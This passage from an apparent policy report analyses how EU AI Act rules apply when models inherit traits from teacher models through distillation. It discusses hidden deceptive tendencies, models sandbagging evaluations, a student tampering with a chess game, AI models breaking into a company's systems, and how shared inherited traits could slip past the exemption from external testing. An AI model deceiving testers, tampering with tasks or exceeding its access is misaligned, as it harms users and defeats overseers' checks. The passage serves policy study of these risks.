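Schmitt, Kruse and colleagues argued in *Transparency as Architecture* (March 2026) that marking synthetic data conflicts with training on it. If many training examples carry the same mark, a model may learn the mark as though it were part of the subject matter. Marks that only machines can read avoid some of this problem, but ordinary processing such as compressing or cropping an image often destroys them. As a compromise, Schmitt and colleagues suggest that suppliers offer a marked version of a dataset for people and another whose marks developers can remove before training.

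That compromise would also remove the evidence that watermark tests depend on. Schmitt and colleagues regard this evidence as contamination of the student, but it is the only reliable trace for someone looking for an undisclosed teacher. Regulators therefore cannot fully have both clean training data and students whose teachers can be identified.

The conflict is probably less severe for text than they suggest. They analyse the law and earlier research without running an experiment, and most of their technical examples concern images. They also read Article 50(2) as requiring a label that people can see, although it mentions only machine-readable marking and detectability. Sander and colleagues found that their students scored about as well on standard tests when trained on watermarked text as on unwatermarked text. A watermark that subtly favours some words seems to do much less damage than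 a visible stamp on every picture.

The law leaves open whether synthetic data made for training needs the same marking as content for the public. Schmitt and colleagues also note that it is unsettled whether removing a watermark before training defeats the requirement that marking be reliable. The Commission's draft code of practice on marking did not resolve either question.

### Is the copier alone responsible?

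On one view, only the copier is responsible for what its model inherits. It chose the teacher, wrote the prompts, selected the answers and decided to sell the result. These choices matter because prompts such as DeepSeek's political ones could produce a trait that the teacher lacks. The copier can also test the student before release, while Anthropic may not know that the student exists. It would also be perverse if a company could use false accounts to obtain a model's answers and then shift responsibility for their faults to the company it had deceived.

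The opposing view is that the maker of a widely used teacher can foresee copying. Anthropic wrote in February that the campaigns were growing, and it is developing changes to its models that would make their outputs less useful for distillation. In July, Uren (2026) published *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, whose title suggests that such efforts will not stop the practice. A company that expects copying also knows the most about its own model's faults. One undetected fault in a popular teacher could spread to many students, including some whose users have never heard of the teacher.

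Even if the teacher's provider foresees copying, it does not control the student. Anthropic cannot decide which answers a copier keeps or correct the finished model. Hidden traits are also less of a concern here than in the owl experiments because, as far as anyone knows, Claude and the suspected students have different base models. Most of what the students might inherit should leave some trace in the answers, which the copier is best placed to inspect.

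The Act largely follows the first view, because it places the duties for a model on that model's provider. This is a reasonable way to decide who answers for the student, leaving aside who would have to compensate someone it harmed. But the maker of a popular teacher could easily help by publishing the lasting faults it finds in its own model. This would help users of the original model and anyone who has to test a suspected copy. A company might reasonably hold back details that would help attackers, but it could still disclose that a model flatters users or favours its maker's products.

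Whether the teacher's provider agreed makes no difference to people who use the student model. A ban on distillation can even leave them worse off if it leads companies to hide teachers they would otherwise have named. Anthropic is entitled to enforce its terms, but the AI Office should not depend on contract disputes to learn where a model's traits came from. It could ask every provider of a recent general-purpose model for a confidential list of teachers, including those used without permission, and compare the lists with the published summaries.

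## A signatory of the Code of Practice: must it look for inherited propensities?

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra partly on text written by GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, according to its training data summary. If one of those older models had a hidden tendency to deceive, the new one could have picked it up. OpenAI has signed the Code of Practice, whose safety and security chapter describes how a provider of a systemic-risk model should look for dangers before release. A company in OpenAI's position has to test its new model for dangerous tendencies whatever their cause. It does not have to find out whether a tendency came from an older model, or run the same tests on that model for comparison.

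### Article 55 and the companies that signed

Article 55 gives providers of systemic-risk models four duties. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, including their sources, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and intrusion. A model is usually classified as systemic-risk because its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

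The article does not specify the methods. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets them out in ten commitments, each divided into numbered measures. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their most advanced models.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list, but Article 55 still applies to them if they provide systemic-risk models in the EU.

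### Identifying risks and their sources

A signatory has to complete a full risk assessment before it places a model on the market. The first step is to list systemic risks, always including these four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The signatory must also look for other risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

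When compiling this list, the signatory must take into account relevant information about the model "and similar models", including incidents and near misses. Samwald and colleagues define a similar model as one the signatory assumes has materially similar capabilities, propensities and affordances (the tools and access that determine what a model can do). A company's previous flagship will often meet this definition, so a known fault in GPT-5.5 could become part of the assessment of GPT-6 Astra.

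The definition is hard to apply to inheritance because it depends on whether teacher and student have similar propensities, which is what the signatory needs to find out. A teacher much larger than its student might not count as similar. But the signatory must also consider relevant information about the student itself, which surely includes the fact that it learned from a teacher with a known fault.

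Next, the signatory examines the possible sources of each risk. One group of sources is the model's propensities, which the Code defines as "inclinations or tendencies of a model to exhibit some behaviours or patterns". This is close to what researchers mean by a trait. The list has ten entries, including:

- misalignment with human intent or values;
- a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, for example to manipulate or deceive;
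- discriminatory bias;
- "lawlessness", meaning disregard for legal duties and other people's legally protected interests;
- resistance to having its goals changed, and power-seeking;
- collusion with other AI models.

Most of the dangerous traits in the inheritance experiments would fit on this list. For example, the student that learned to tamper with a chess game had a tendency to use its capabilities harmfully.

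None of the ten entries mentions where a propensity comes from, but other measures connect propensities with training data. Measure 3.1 suggests that signatories review training data, for example for signs of poisoning or tampering. Measure 5.1 gives filtering as an example of a safety mitigation, including the filtering of "data that might result in undesirable model propensities", such as reasoning text that misrepresents how a model reached its answer. The drafters therefore knew that a model can acquire bad tendencies from data, but the owl teacher's number sequences would pass a check for tampering and contain nothing for a filter to remove.

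A propensity also matters under this chapter only if it contributes to a systemic risk. Such a risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread widely through the products built on the model. Discriminatory bias is on the list, but it might fail this test if much weaker models are just as biased.

However, inheritance can make a risk more serious. Samwald and colleagues list compounding and being hard to reverse among the features that aggravate a risk. The risk from a trait that each generation of models passes on to the next could have both features.

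### What the evaluations have to find

Under Measure 3.2, signatories must test the model's propensities as well as its capabilities, using methods that are at least state of the art. The tests must include open-ended exploration "with a view to identifying unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties".

The best argument that the rules cover inheritance is that a signatory must assess the model as it is. If GPT-6 Astra deceives its users, the deception is part of the model's risk whether it came from GPT-5.5, from the web or from a badly designed reward. OpenAI cannot excuse it to the AI Office by saying that it came from GPT-5.5. A rule that covered only inherited propensities would be weaker, since a provider could dispute whether a propensity was inherited.

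Other parts of the chapter support this reading. A signatory must gather information that is not tied to one model, for instance by reviewing the scientific literature, and use it to design its evaluations. Anyone competently reviewing the literature in late 2026 would find the *Nature* paper on subliminal learning, which recommends that evaluators examine where models and their data come from. The Code defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, beyond best practice, so the standard rises as researchers learn more. Signatories also accept the precautionary principle for risks that science cannot yet fully assess.

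But evaluations find only what testers look for. Open-ended testing helps, but no tester can try everything, and some traits appear only under specific conditions, such as answering in French whenever a woman's name appears. No measure requires the signatory to test the teacher alongside the student, to test a version of the student trained without the teacher's outputs, or even to give its testers a list of the teachers. A signatory could therefore carry out every evaluation competently and still release a model with a dangerous inherited trait.

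The Code's rules on how to test reduce this problem. Signatories must try to prevent the model from deceiving its testers, for example by deliberately performing badly, and must test it under conditions that match how people will use it. Matching those conditions is useful because Nief and colleagues found that a student model's preference for wolves almost disappeared when they removed the system prompt. Testing teams must also receive adequate access, which can include the model's internal activity, relevant training data and earlier evaluation results. Under the Code, 20 business days is enough time to test for most risks.

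With that access, a team could compare the model's internals before and after it trained on the teacher's outputs, but the Code does not require this. The most defensible conclusion is that a signatory must test for a dangerous propensity once it has a specific reason to suspect one, such as a known fault in a teacher. If nobody has noticed the trait in the teacher, the signatory must still search competently, but it can meet that duty without finding anything.

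### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

A signatory may release a model only if it judges the systemic risks to be acceptable. It usually judges them against risk tiers that it has defined in advance. The Code's Safety and Security chapter requires these tiers to be based on capabilities and adds that they "may additionally incorporate model propensities". Two models with the same capabilities can therefore fall into the same tier even if one of them has inherited a tendency to deceive.

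METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* is a template for developers based mainly on the Code's third draft. Its unacceptable tier for deceptive models depends on whether a model is aware enough of its situation and skilled enough at concealment to undermine human control undetected, not on how often it tries.

Relying on capabilities makes sense because testers can measure a skill more reliably than an inclination, and a model that cannot conceal anything is not very dangerous even if it is strongly inclined to conceal things. Setting a limit on capabilities in effect means assuming the worst about the model's propensities, whether or not it inherited them.

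This protection ends once a model passes the limit. The signatory then has to argue that safeguards make the risk acceptable, usually in part by claiming that the model is not inclined to misuse its skills. It therefore matters a great deal whether the model could have inherited such an inclination from an earlier model. The signatory must take the results of its propensity tests into account and leave a safety margin for what they may have missed, but the Code does not set the size of that margin.

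### The report to the AI Office

By the time it releases the model, the signatory must normally give the AI Office a Model Report explaining why the risks are acceptable. The AI Office can allow a delay of up to 15 business days if the signatory sends an interim report. The Model Report is separate from the documentation form in the transparency chapter and contains much more about the model's behaviour.

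Measure 7.1 comes closest to requiring a comparison with the teacher. The signatory must describe the model's capabilities, propensities, training method and training data, including "how these differ from other models they have made available on the market". Since OpenAI has released GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, its report on GPT-6 Astra should describe how the new model's propensities differ from theirs. The measure requires only a high-level description, which OpenAI can base on tests it ran at different times for different purposes. It does not require a comparison with unreleased teachers or other companies' models.

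Under the same measure, the signatory must report the model's past and planned uses, including any role in developing other models. The AI Office should therefore be able to learn from the report on a teacher model that the provider plans to train a successor on the teacher's outputs. The signatory must also outline how it intends to develop the model over the next six months, including any use of other AI models to do so, and how later versions may differ in their propensities. Together, these reports could give the AI Office a fairly good record of one company's line of models.

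Signatories must also describe the limitations of their mitigations. Google DeepMind had poor results with filtering, so a signatory that relies on it should report that filtering may not stop a model from inheriting propensities.

After release, the signatory must update its report if something materially undermines the case for releasing the model, such as a change in the model's propensities or a serious incident involving a similar model. If further training on a teacher's outputs would cause such a change, the signatory must complete a new full assessment before releasing the updated version. For its most capable models, it must normally send an updated report every six months.

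The public sees much less, because signatories have to publish a summary only if doing so is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and the summary can leave out sensitive commercial information. A company may therefore have tested its model for faults inherited from a teacher model and told the AI Office but not its customers.

### Serious incidents and their causes

If a hidden trait causes serious harm, the signatory has to report the harm to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. The deadline runs from the day the signatory learns that its model was involved.

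| Harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The first report covers what happened, who was harmed and what the company is doing about it. Later reports must add a root cause analysis, which describes the outputs that led to the incident and "the factors that contributed to their generation". The company must submit a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

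Here the signatory must ask why the model behaved as it did, and a teacher could be a contributing factor. The text gives examples closer to the event, namely the user's inputs and safeguards that failed or were bypassed. An investigator could conclude that the model ignored its instructions and not ask how it learned to do so. Tracing the behaviour to a teacher would also require records of which model wrote which training examples. Samwald and colleagues recognise in a recital that companies may lose relevant information if they start collecting it only after an incident, which is a good argument for keeping those records from the start.

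An incident with one model can also require a signatory to reassess similar models. Suppose GPT-5.5 caused an accident because of a trait that nobody had noticed. If GPT-6 Astra counts as a similar model, OpenAI could have to reassess it. But this duty depends on similarity rather than descent, so a much smaller model trained on GPT-5.5's outputs might have the same trait and still not count as similar.

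### From "safely derived" to "similarly safe or safer" models

During the drafting, developers wanted to avoid repeating an expensive assessment for every variant of a model. The third draft, which the European Commission (2025) opened for written comments until 30 March 2025, included a category of "safely derived" models. As METR describes the idea in its template, a developer that makes minor modifications to a model it has already assessed may skip some or all of the process if the reasons for accepting the original's risk clearly apply to the new version too.

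Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025) welcomed the attempt to avoid duplicated work on derived models but objected to the choice of mandatory risks. The company, which hosts open models, described loss of control as closer to science fiction than to a plausible hazard, and suggested making it optional at first, along with weapons and manipulation. An inherited readiness to deceive belongs mainly under loss of control, so a company would not automatically have had to consider it under this proposal. The drafters kept all four risks mandatory, and the objection looks weaker since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026.

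The final Code replaces "safely derived" with "similarly safe or safer", and METR (2025) changed the corresponding section of its template in August. A provider may now compare its model with any "safe reference model" that it knows well enough, even if neither was made from the other. A student with its own pre-training would hardly have counted as a minor modification of its teacher, but it can now qualify for lighter treatment by resembling the teacher.

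The provider of a qualifying model does not have to use independent external evaluators before release, give outside evaluators free access afterwards, or publish a summary of the Model Report. If the model qualifies for every risk the provider has identified, the six-monthly updates are not required either. The provider still has to carry out its own evaluations.

### A student with a hidden trait under the lighter rules

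Suppose a company's flagship model conceals its own mistakes whenever it works on financial records, and nobody has noticed. The company trains a cheaper model on the flagship's outputs. The cheaper model inherits this behavior and is still in the systemic-risk tier. The company names the flagship as its safe reference model.

| Condition for lighter treatment | Does the student meet it? |
|---|---|
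| The reference model passed a full assessment, or was on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025 | Yes, because the assessment missed the habit |
| The provider knows the reference model well | Yes, because it built the model |
| The provider foresees no materially different way for the student to cause harm | Yes, because it does not know about the habit |
| The student scores no higher on relevant light benchmarks, apart from harmless minor increases | Yes, because it is weaker than its teacher |
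| No known difference from the reference model is likely to increase the risk materially | Yes, because the teacher has the same habit |
| The provider has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk is higher or unacceptable | Probably, unless it has noticed warning signs |

The concept fails at the fifth condition. The teacher and student share an inherited trait, so a search for differences between them cannot reveal it. The student is then exempt from the external testing that would have given someone outside the company a chance to notice the trait.

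A teacher released before July 2025 can serve as a reference model without having gone through the Code's assessment. If a provider lacks information about the reference model, it must leave a wide safety margin, but the Code assumes that a provider has enough insight into every model it developed itself.

If the company later discovers the habit in its flagship, the flagship probably loses its status as a safe reference model. The company then has six months to find another reference model or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. It may have to update the student's Model Report sooner, because it can no longer justify its original conclusion.

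The lighter rules are less of a problem for new flagship models, because a model that clearly outperforms all its predecessors on the relevant benchmarks cannot qualify for them and gets the full assessment. The gap mainly concerns cheaper student models, which companies often distil from a flagship and which may have more users than the flagship does.

### The Commission's work in 2026

In 2026, the AI Office worked on how signatories should apply the chapter. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports that the office proposed a system for scoring outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence at a July workshop. Evaluators should have expertise in the risk they are testing for and be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. For inherited traits, the office could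 usefully add experience in examining a model's internals to these criteria.

In October, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offered a legal analysis and a checklist for Commitment 8, which covers who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. Companies can easily leave inherited traits without a responsible department. One team may choose the teacher model and generate the data, while another tests the finished model months later, perhaps without knowing which teacher the first team used. Commitment 8 requires companies to give the people responsible for risk adequate access to information, which should include a list of teacher models.

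The Commission also meets with signatories in a taskforce that the AI Office chairs. According to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, the third meeting dealt with forecasting new capabilities and identifying manipulation scenarios. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that the fourth, on 17 July, discussed how information about models' behaviour in real use could supplement pre-release tests. Such information could help reveal traits that appear only under unusual conditions, because millions of users will try far more situations than any team of testers.

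Participants in the July meeting also examined clauses that let a company change its safety approach if competitors release increasingly capable and possibly unsafe models. The AI Office insisted that companies use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances. Slow and uncertain work, such as a search for hidden traits, would be among the easiest for a company to drop under competitive pressure.

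### Testing students against their teachers

A company that wanted to look for inheritance directly could run the same tests on four models: the teacher, the student's base model, the finished student and a control student. The control would have the same starting weights and training as the real student, but with a different teacher's outputs. For each trait, the company could then calculate

share passed on = (student's rate − control's rate) ÷ (teacher's rate − control's rate)

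A result near 0 suggests that the trait did not pass to the student, and one near 1 suggests that it passed almost fully. Conmy's censorship experiment gives a rough example, with the untrained student as the control. The teacher denied documented facts 44% of the time, and the student's rate rose from 1% to 48%, so the share is (48 − 1) ÷ (44 − 1), or about 1.1. When a more honest model answered the questions about China, the student's rate reached 5%, which gives a share of about 0.1.

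The control is essential because the teacher and student may behave alike for other reasons, such as training on the same web pages. Comparing only the two models would show that they share a propensity, but not that the student inherited it from the teacher.

One objection is the cost of testing, though simple tests cost little. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a trait that appears in 3% of answers from one that appears in 1%, a tester needs about 800 answers from each model. Testing four models for a hundred traits would take 320,000 answers. At 1,000 tokens per answer and $10 per million tokens, they would cost about $3,200. Tests in which a model works for hours as an agent cost far more.

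The control student is the expensive part. A company that trains frontier models can afford to repeat a short fine-tuning stage with different data, but not the pre-training of a flagship model. It could use a smaller control, but the result would be less informative because hidden inheritance depends so much on the starting weights.

The more serious objection is that the methods are immature. If a company compares two models on a hundred traits at the usual 5% error rate, about five traits would seem to differ by chance alone. Stricter statistics solve that problem but require a little over twice as many answers, and they don't help with traits that nobody put on the list. Feng and colleagues found that the wording of a question can also hide a trait. Methods that detect a trait from a model's weights have mostly worked on student models whose traits the researchers had planted themselves.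 Time spent on these comparisons could leave a company with less time to test whether the model is dangerous.

Access is another difficulty. A signatory can test its own old models if it has kept them, but it may not be able to inspect the internals of another company's model or find out how that model was trained. A separate control for each teacher is unrealistic for a provider like NVIDIA, which has more than 70.

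These objections are good reasons not to require a full four-model comparison for every release yet. They are much weaker against a smaller duty for signatories to list the student's teachers in the Model Report, test the student for each teacher's known dangerous faults, and report the teacher's results next to the student's. The AI Office could encourage this without changing the Code, since signatories must already describe how their models differ and include all relevant test results.

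Signatories could also test their training process with a model organism, a model in which researchers deliberately create a fault so they can study it. The Code lists model organisms among its examples of evaluation methods. A company could plant a harmless but unusual habit in a copy of the teacher, use that copy to generate training data, and check whether a trial student picks up the habit despite the filters. This would show how easily traits pass through the company's process, but not which traits the real student has inherited.

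### Providers outside the systemic-risk tier

Providers of other general-purpose models have none of these duties. Article 53 does not require them to test for deception, lawlessness or any other propensity. They do not have to send a Model Report or, under Article 55, report serious incidents.

The safety and security chapter was deliberately written for a small number of providers. In a statement on the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act, the experts who drafted it said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to it. Its demands would be excessive for a university or a travel agency. But distillation mostly produces small models, so many models distilled from a systemic-risk model will fall outside the systemic-risk tier. In a recital, signatories recognise the importance of cooperating with companies that modify or build on their models, but no measure expressly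 requires them to warn those companies about inherited traits. If OpenAI found a dangerous trait in GPT-5.5, it would have to deal with the systemic risk from its own models, but it would not be expressly required to warn developers who had trained smaller models on GPT-5.5's answers.

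## A biased hiring tool: who answers for harm from an inherited trait

A developer that trains its model on answers from another company's model may never learn about the older model's faults, and the people affected by products built on the new model may not either. This invented example traces one such fault from the older model to a rejected job applicant.

Company A sells access to a large general-purpose model, which it made by training another developer's open model much further. A's model gives slightly lower marks to job applicants with Arabic names, and nobody at A has noticed. To build a model for office work, Company B downloads the same open model and fine-tunes it on 50,000 answers from A's model about spreadsheets, meeting notes and business letters. B first deletes every answer that mentions a job application or a person's name, so the remaining data show no trace of the bias.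 B's model picks up the bias anyway, because it started from the same weights as A's.

Company C licenses B's model, builds a tool that scores CVs, and starts selling it in January 2028. An employer uses the tool to choose whom to interview and rejects Amina, a well-qualified engineer, because of her low score.

Suppose the tool shortlists 30% of CVs under German names but only 24% of the same CVs under Arabic names. If 20 people with Arabic names apply for a job, the bias keeps about one of them off the shortlist (20 × 0.06 = 1.2). Neither Amina nor the employer could notice this from a single vacancy. The example is plausible because in one of the number-sequence experiments, a student model learned to treat prompts with women's names differently.

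### A and B as model companies

Assuming A's further training used more than a third as much compute as the original model's training, A is the provider of a general-purpose model, so Article 53 applies to it. Article 53 does not require A to test for bias in hiring. Article 55 would require A to look for the bias only if the model carried systemic risk and the bias contributed to that risk.

B is not a provider under the one-third rule, because it fine-tuned on about 50 million tokens (at 1,000 tokens per answer), a tiny fraction of what the open model's developer used. B therefore has no duties under Article 53, even though it chose the combination of teacher and base model that allowed the bias to transfer. It does have a duty under a different part of the Act, because it supplies a model to the maker of a high-risk system.

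### What C must do before selling the tool

The Act classifies AI systems for selecting job applicants as high-risk, so C has by far the most duties of the three. It must manage risks throughout the tool's life, keep technical documentation, design the tool so that people can oversee it, and monitor it after sale. Three of C's duties bear directly on the inherited bias:

- Under Article 9, C must identify and reduce known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.
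- Under Article 10, C must examine its data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them.
- Under Article 15, the tool must be appropriately accurate and robust. The documentation must also state how accurate it is for the specific groups of people on whom employers will use it.

It is unclear whether Article 10 covers the 50,000 answers that B used. C trained no model, and for systems developed without training, the article covers only the test data. But the tool depends on a trained model, and excluding that model's data would let a company avoid most of the article by buying a model instead of training one. Covering these answers would make little difference here. A's answers about spreadsheets would pass any inspection for errors or prejudice, so only a test of the finished tool can reveal the bias.

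C can easily run that test by scoring the same invented CVs under German and Arabic names and comparing the results. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 30% and 24%, it needs about 860 CVs with each kind of name, or fewer if it compares each CV with its copy under the other name. At 2,000 tokens per CV and $10 per million tokens, the test would cost about $35.

C may also want to check the tool on real applicants, which could require data on their ethnic origin. Article 4a permits the use of such data under strict safeguards. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment that introduced the article, lets companies use this permission before the high-risk duties begin, so that they can prepare. C would not need the permission to check for bias by sex or age, because data protection law does not treat either as sensitive data.

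The Act lets providers of hiring systems assess their own compliance, so no outsider has to approve the tool. Those providers also have little technical guidance so far. The European Parliament reports that only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026, and it concerns quality management.

### The postponed dates

The high-risk duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for hiring tools. C's launch in January 2028 is after that date. If C had sold the first copy in November 2027, it could have kept selling the same tool indefinitely without meeting these duties, as long as it did not significantly change the design. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

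This exemption could protect a biased tool for years. A recital in the Act equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", broadly an unplanned change that affects the system's compliance or a change to its purpose. Replacing the tool's model with an unrelated one would probably count. A small update from B, trained on a few thousand more of A's answers, might look like routine maintenance even though it could introduce a new bias.

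### What C can demand, and from whom

C needs information from its suppliers to meet these duties. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies an AI model used in that system to make a written agreement. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, which gives the amended text, the agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act.

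The words "AI model" are new. The earlier wording, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 25* reproduces, listed only systems, tools, services, components and processes. The new wording covers suppliers of any AI model, although MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* describes the change as extending duties to cooperate to providers of general-purpose models. B must therefore cooperate with C even though B is not a provider under Article 53. The amendment also lets authorities fine companies that breach paragraph 4, up to the same limits as for providers of general-purpose models, or less for smaller companies.

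In *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, Schnurr (2026) suggests what suppliers might share for each duty. Applied to B, his suggestions would give C only limited help.

| C's duty | What B might share | Would it reveal the bias? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Intended purpose, known risks, countermeasures and scope of testing | Only if B tested for it |
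| Data governance (Article 10) | Type and general content of the data, quality checks, known gaps and results of bias assessments | No, though it could show that A's model wrote the data |
| Accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | How performance varies, how B measured it and what makes it worse | Only if B compared names |

Schnurr would limit requests to what C needs for a specific duty, but suggests allowing wider requests about inputs that strongly influence the tool's risks. A's answers made up all of B's fine-tuning data, so C has a good case for asking which model B used as a teacher. Schnurr also recommends that suppliers report some things without being asked, such as newly discovered risks. This would matter if B learned of the bias only after C had started selling the tool.

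C's position is much weaker against companies further up the chain. A supplied a service that B used to make a model, but nothing of A's is "used or integrated" in the hiring tool in the ordinary sense. The open model's developer is closer to the tool, because the tool contains that model's weights. The exemption in paragraph 4 for free and open-source components does not cover general-purpose models, so on a literal reading the developer would need a written agreement with C, even though it may never have heard of C.

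Schnurr considers this unworkable. He proposes that the duty bind only suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system, and that each company get information from its own suppliers and pass it on. Suppliers could also rule out high-risk uses in their terms, unless they knew of such a use and accepted it. He wrote the paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, with support from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, among others. Companies that supply AI services would benefit from narrow duties.

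The proposal is sensible for an online service that a tool calls, but it fails for inherited traits. C could ask B about A's model, but B could pass on only what A had agreed to tell it. At $10 per million tokens, B's 50,000 answers would have cost about $500, and A is unlikely to negotiate special terms with such a small customer. If B had copied the answers without permission, it would have no contract under which to ask A for information. C's best protection is to buy B's model only if B names its teacher and base model.

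### The employer's duties

The employer is the tool's deployer because it uses the tool in its professional activities. Under Article 26, which also applies from December 2027, the employer must follow C's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the tool, and keep its logs for at least six months. It must tell applicants that it uses the tool to help decide about them. If the employer has reason to think the tool endangers fundamental rights, it must stop using the tool and inform C and the authorities.

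Teichmann (2026) writes in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* that an employer should foresee that such a tool could discriminate and must check for relevant biases. Article 26 is less demanding. It requires the employer to monitor the tool on the basis of C's instructions, so a bias check is clearly mandatory only if the instructions require one. The fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27 does not normally apply to private employers.

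Amina can ask the employer to explain the tool's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. She might learn that her score was 61 and the cut-off was 65. She would not learn that the same CV would have scored 66 under another name, because the employer does not know this.

An employer can also take on C's role, for example by buying a general office assistant built on B's model and using it to rank CVs. Under Article 25(1), anyone who changes the purpose of a general system so that it becomes high-risk becomes its provider. The assistant's maker would then have to give the employer documentation, known failure modes and access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn the assistant into a high-risk system. A sentence in its terms of use might be enough to avoid these duties.

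### Complaints under the Act

Article 89 gives system providers a right to complain to the AI Office. According to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), the complainant must identify itself, explain why it qualifies, and say why it believes that a provider of a general-purpose model has infringed Articles 53 to 55. The Commission encourages supporting evidence and handles complaints confidentially.

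C qualifies to complain but has few grounds for doing so. B is not a provider under those articles, and A does not breach Article 53 just by having a biased model. C could complain about A only if it found some other failure, such as a missing training data summary. If B supplies only a model, it cannot use this complaint channel, because it is not the provider of an AI system.

Amina cannot use this channel, and the European Commission's general complaint form, the *AI Act complaints tool*, excludes infringements of Articles 53 to 55. But under Article 85 anyone can complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that supervises most AI systems, so she can complain about C or the employer. The amended Article 77 may help her more. It lets national bodies that enforce non-discrimination law obtain documentation through the market surveillance authority, even when the authority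 has to request it from C. An equality body could use it to check whether C ever compared German and Arabic names.

### Why product liability does not help Amina

Fines under the Act do not compensate victims, as Teichmann notes, and the Commission's Guidelines expressly leave civil liability aside. The most obvious source of compensation would be the new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether a company sells it on a disk or as an online service.

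The directive covers only certain kinds of damage, however:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised harm to mental health;
- damage to property, apart from the defective product itself and property used only for professional purposes;
- destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes.

Losing a job opportunity is not one of these. Under a recital, pure economic loss and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves. Amina would have a claim only if the rejection caused a recognised psychological illness, and she would still have to show that a biased CV score makes the tool unsafe in the directive's sense.

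### Is a teacher's output a component?

The directive is much more useful when an inherited trait injures someone. Suppose C had instead used B's model in a program that helps hospitals decide which patients need urgent care, and the program had inherited a tendency to underrate chest pain in women. A woman whose heart attack went untreated could claim against C as the manufacturer. She could also claim against B, because the maker of a defective component is liable if the component made the product defective. Each would be liable for the full amount and could then seek a contribution from the other. If B had released its model as free and open-source software outside any commercial activity, only C would be liable.

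The directive also makes the claim easier to prove. Once the patient has shown that her claim is plausible, the court can order C to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test results, with protection for trade secrets. The court presumes that the program was defective if C refuses, or if C broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the patient need only show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. C can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

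Whether A is also liable depends on whether its answers count as a component of B's model. The directive defines a component as any tangible or intangible item, raw material or related service integrated into or interconnected with a product. A lawyer for the patient could argue that the answers are a raw material, like contaminated flour in a loaf of bread.

The comparison is weak, because the flour is still in the bread, while B's model contains weights that B's training adjusted in response to the answers. A recital also states that information is not a product, and answers about spreadsheets are information. A's service is not a "related service" either, because that term covers only digital services that the product needs to perform one of its functions, and B's model would keep working if A shut down. A teacher that supplied only training data is therefore probably not a component maker.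 That conclusion would change if the hospital program sent questions to A's model while in use.

If the trait was hidden, C might also raise the development-risk defence. A manufacturer escapes liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time the product came onto the market made it impossible to discover the defect, though member states may exclude this defence in some cases. The test is what anyone could have discovered, not what C knew. Researchers have described hidden inheritance since July 2025, and C could have found this bias by changing the patient's sex in test cases. The defence would be stronger if the trait appeared only in response to a rare trigger that no known method could find.

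### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The AI Liability Directive, a second law that the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have suited Amina's case better. It would have made fault-based claims easier for any kind of damage that national law recognises, and the Commission gave discrimination in AI-assisted recruitment as an example. A court could have ordered C to disclose evidence about the tool. If C had broken a relevant duty, such as the duty to look for bias, the court could have presumed that this failure caused the tool's biased output.

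The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, having announced in February that it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims for fault now depend on each member state's ordinary rules. Teichmann, writing in June 2026, still treats the proposal as pending and relies on it to connect the Act's duties to compensation. Even if adopted, the directive would have done little against A, because A had broken no duty that could trigger the presumption.

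### What discrimination law offers

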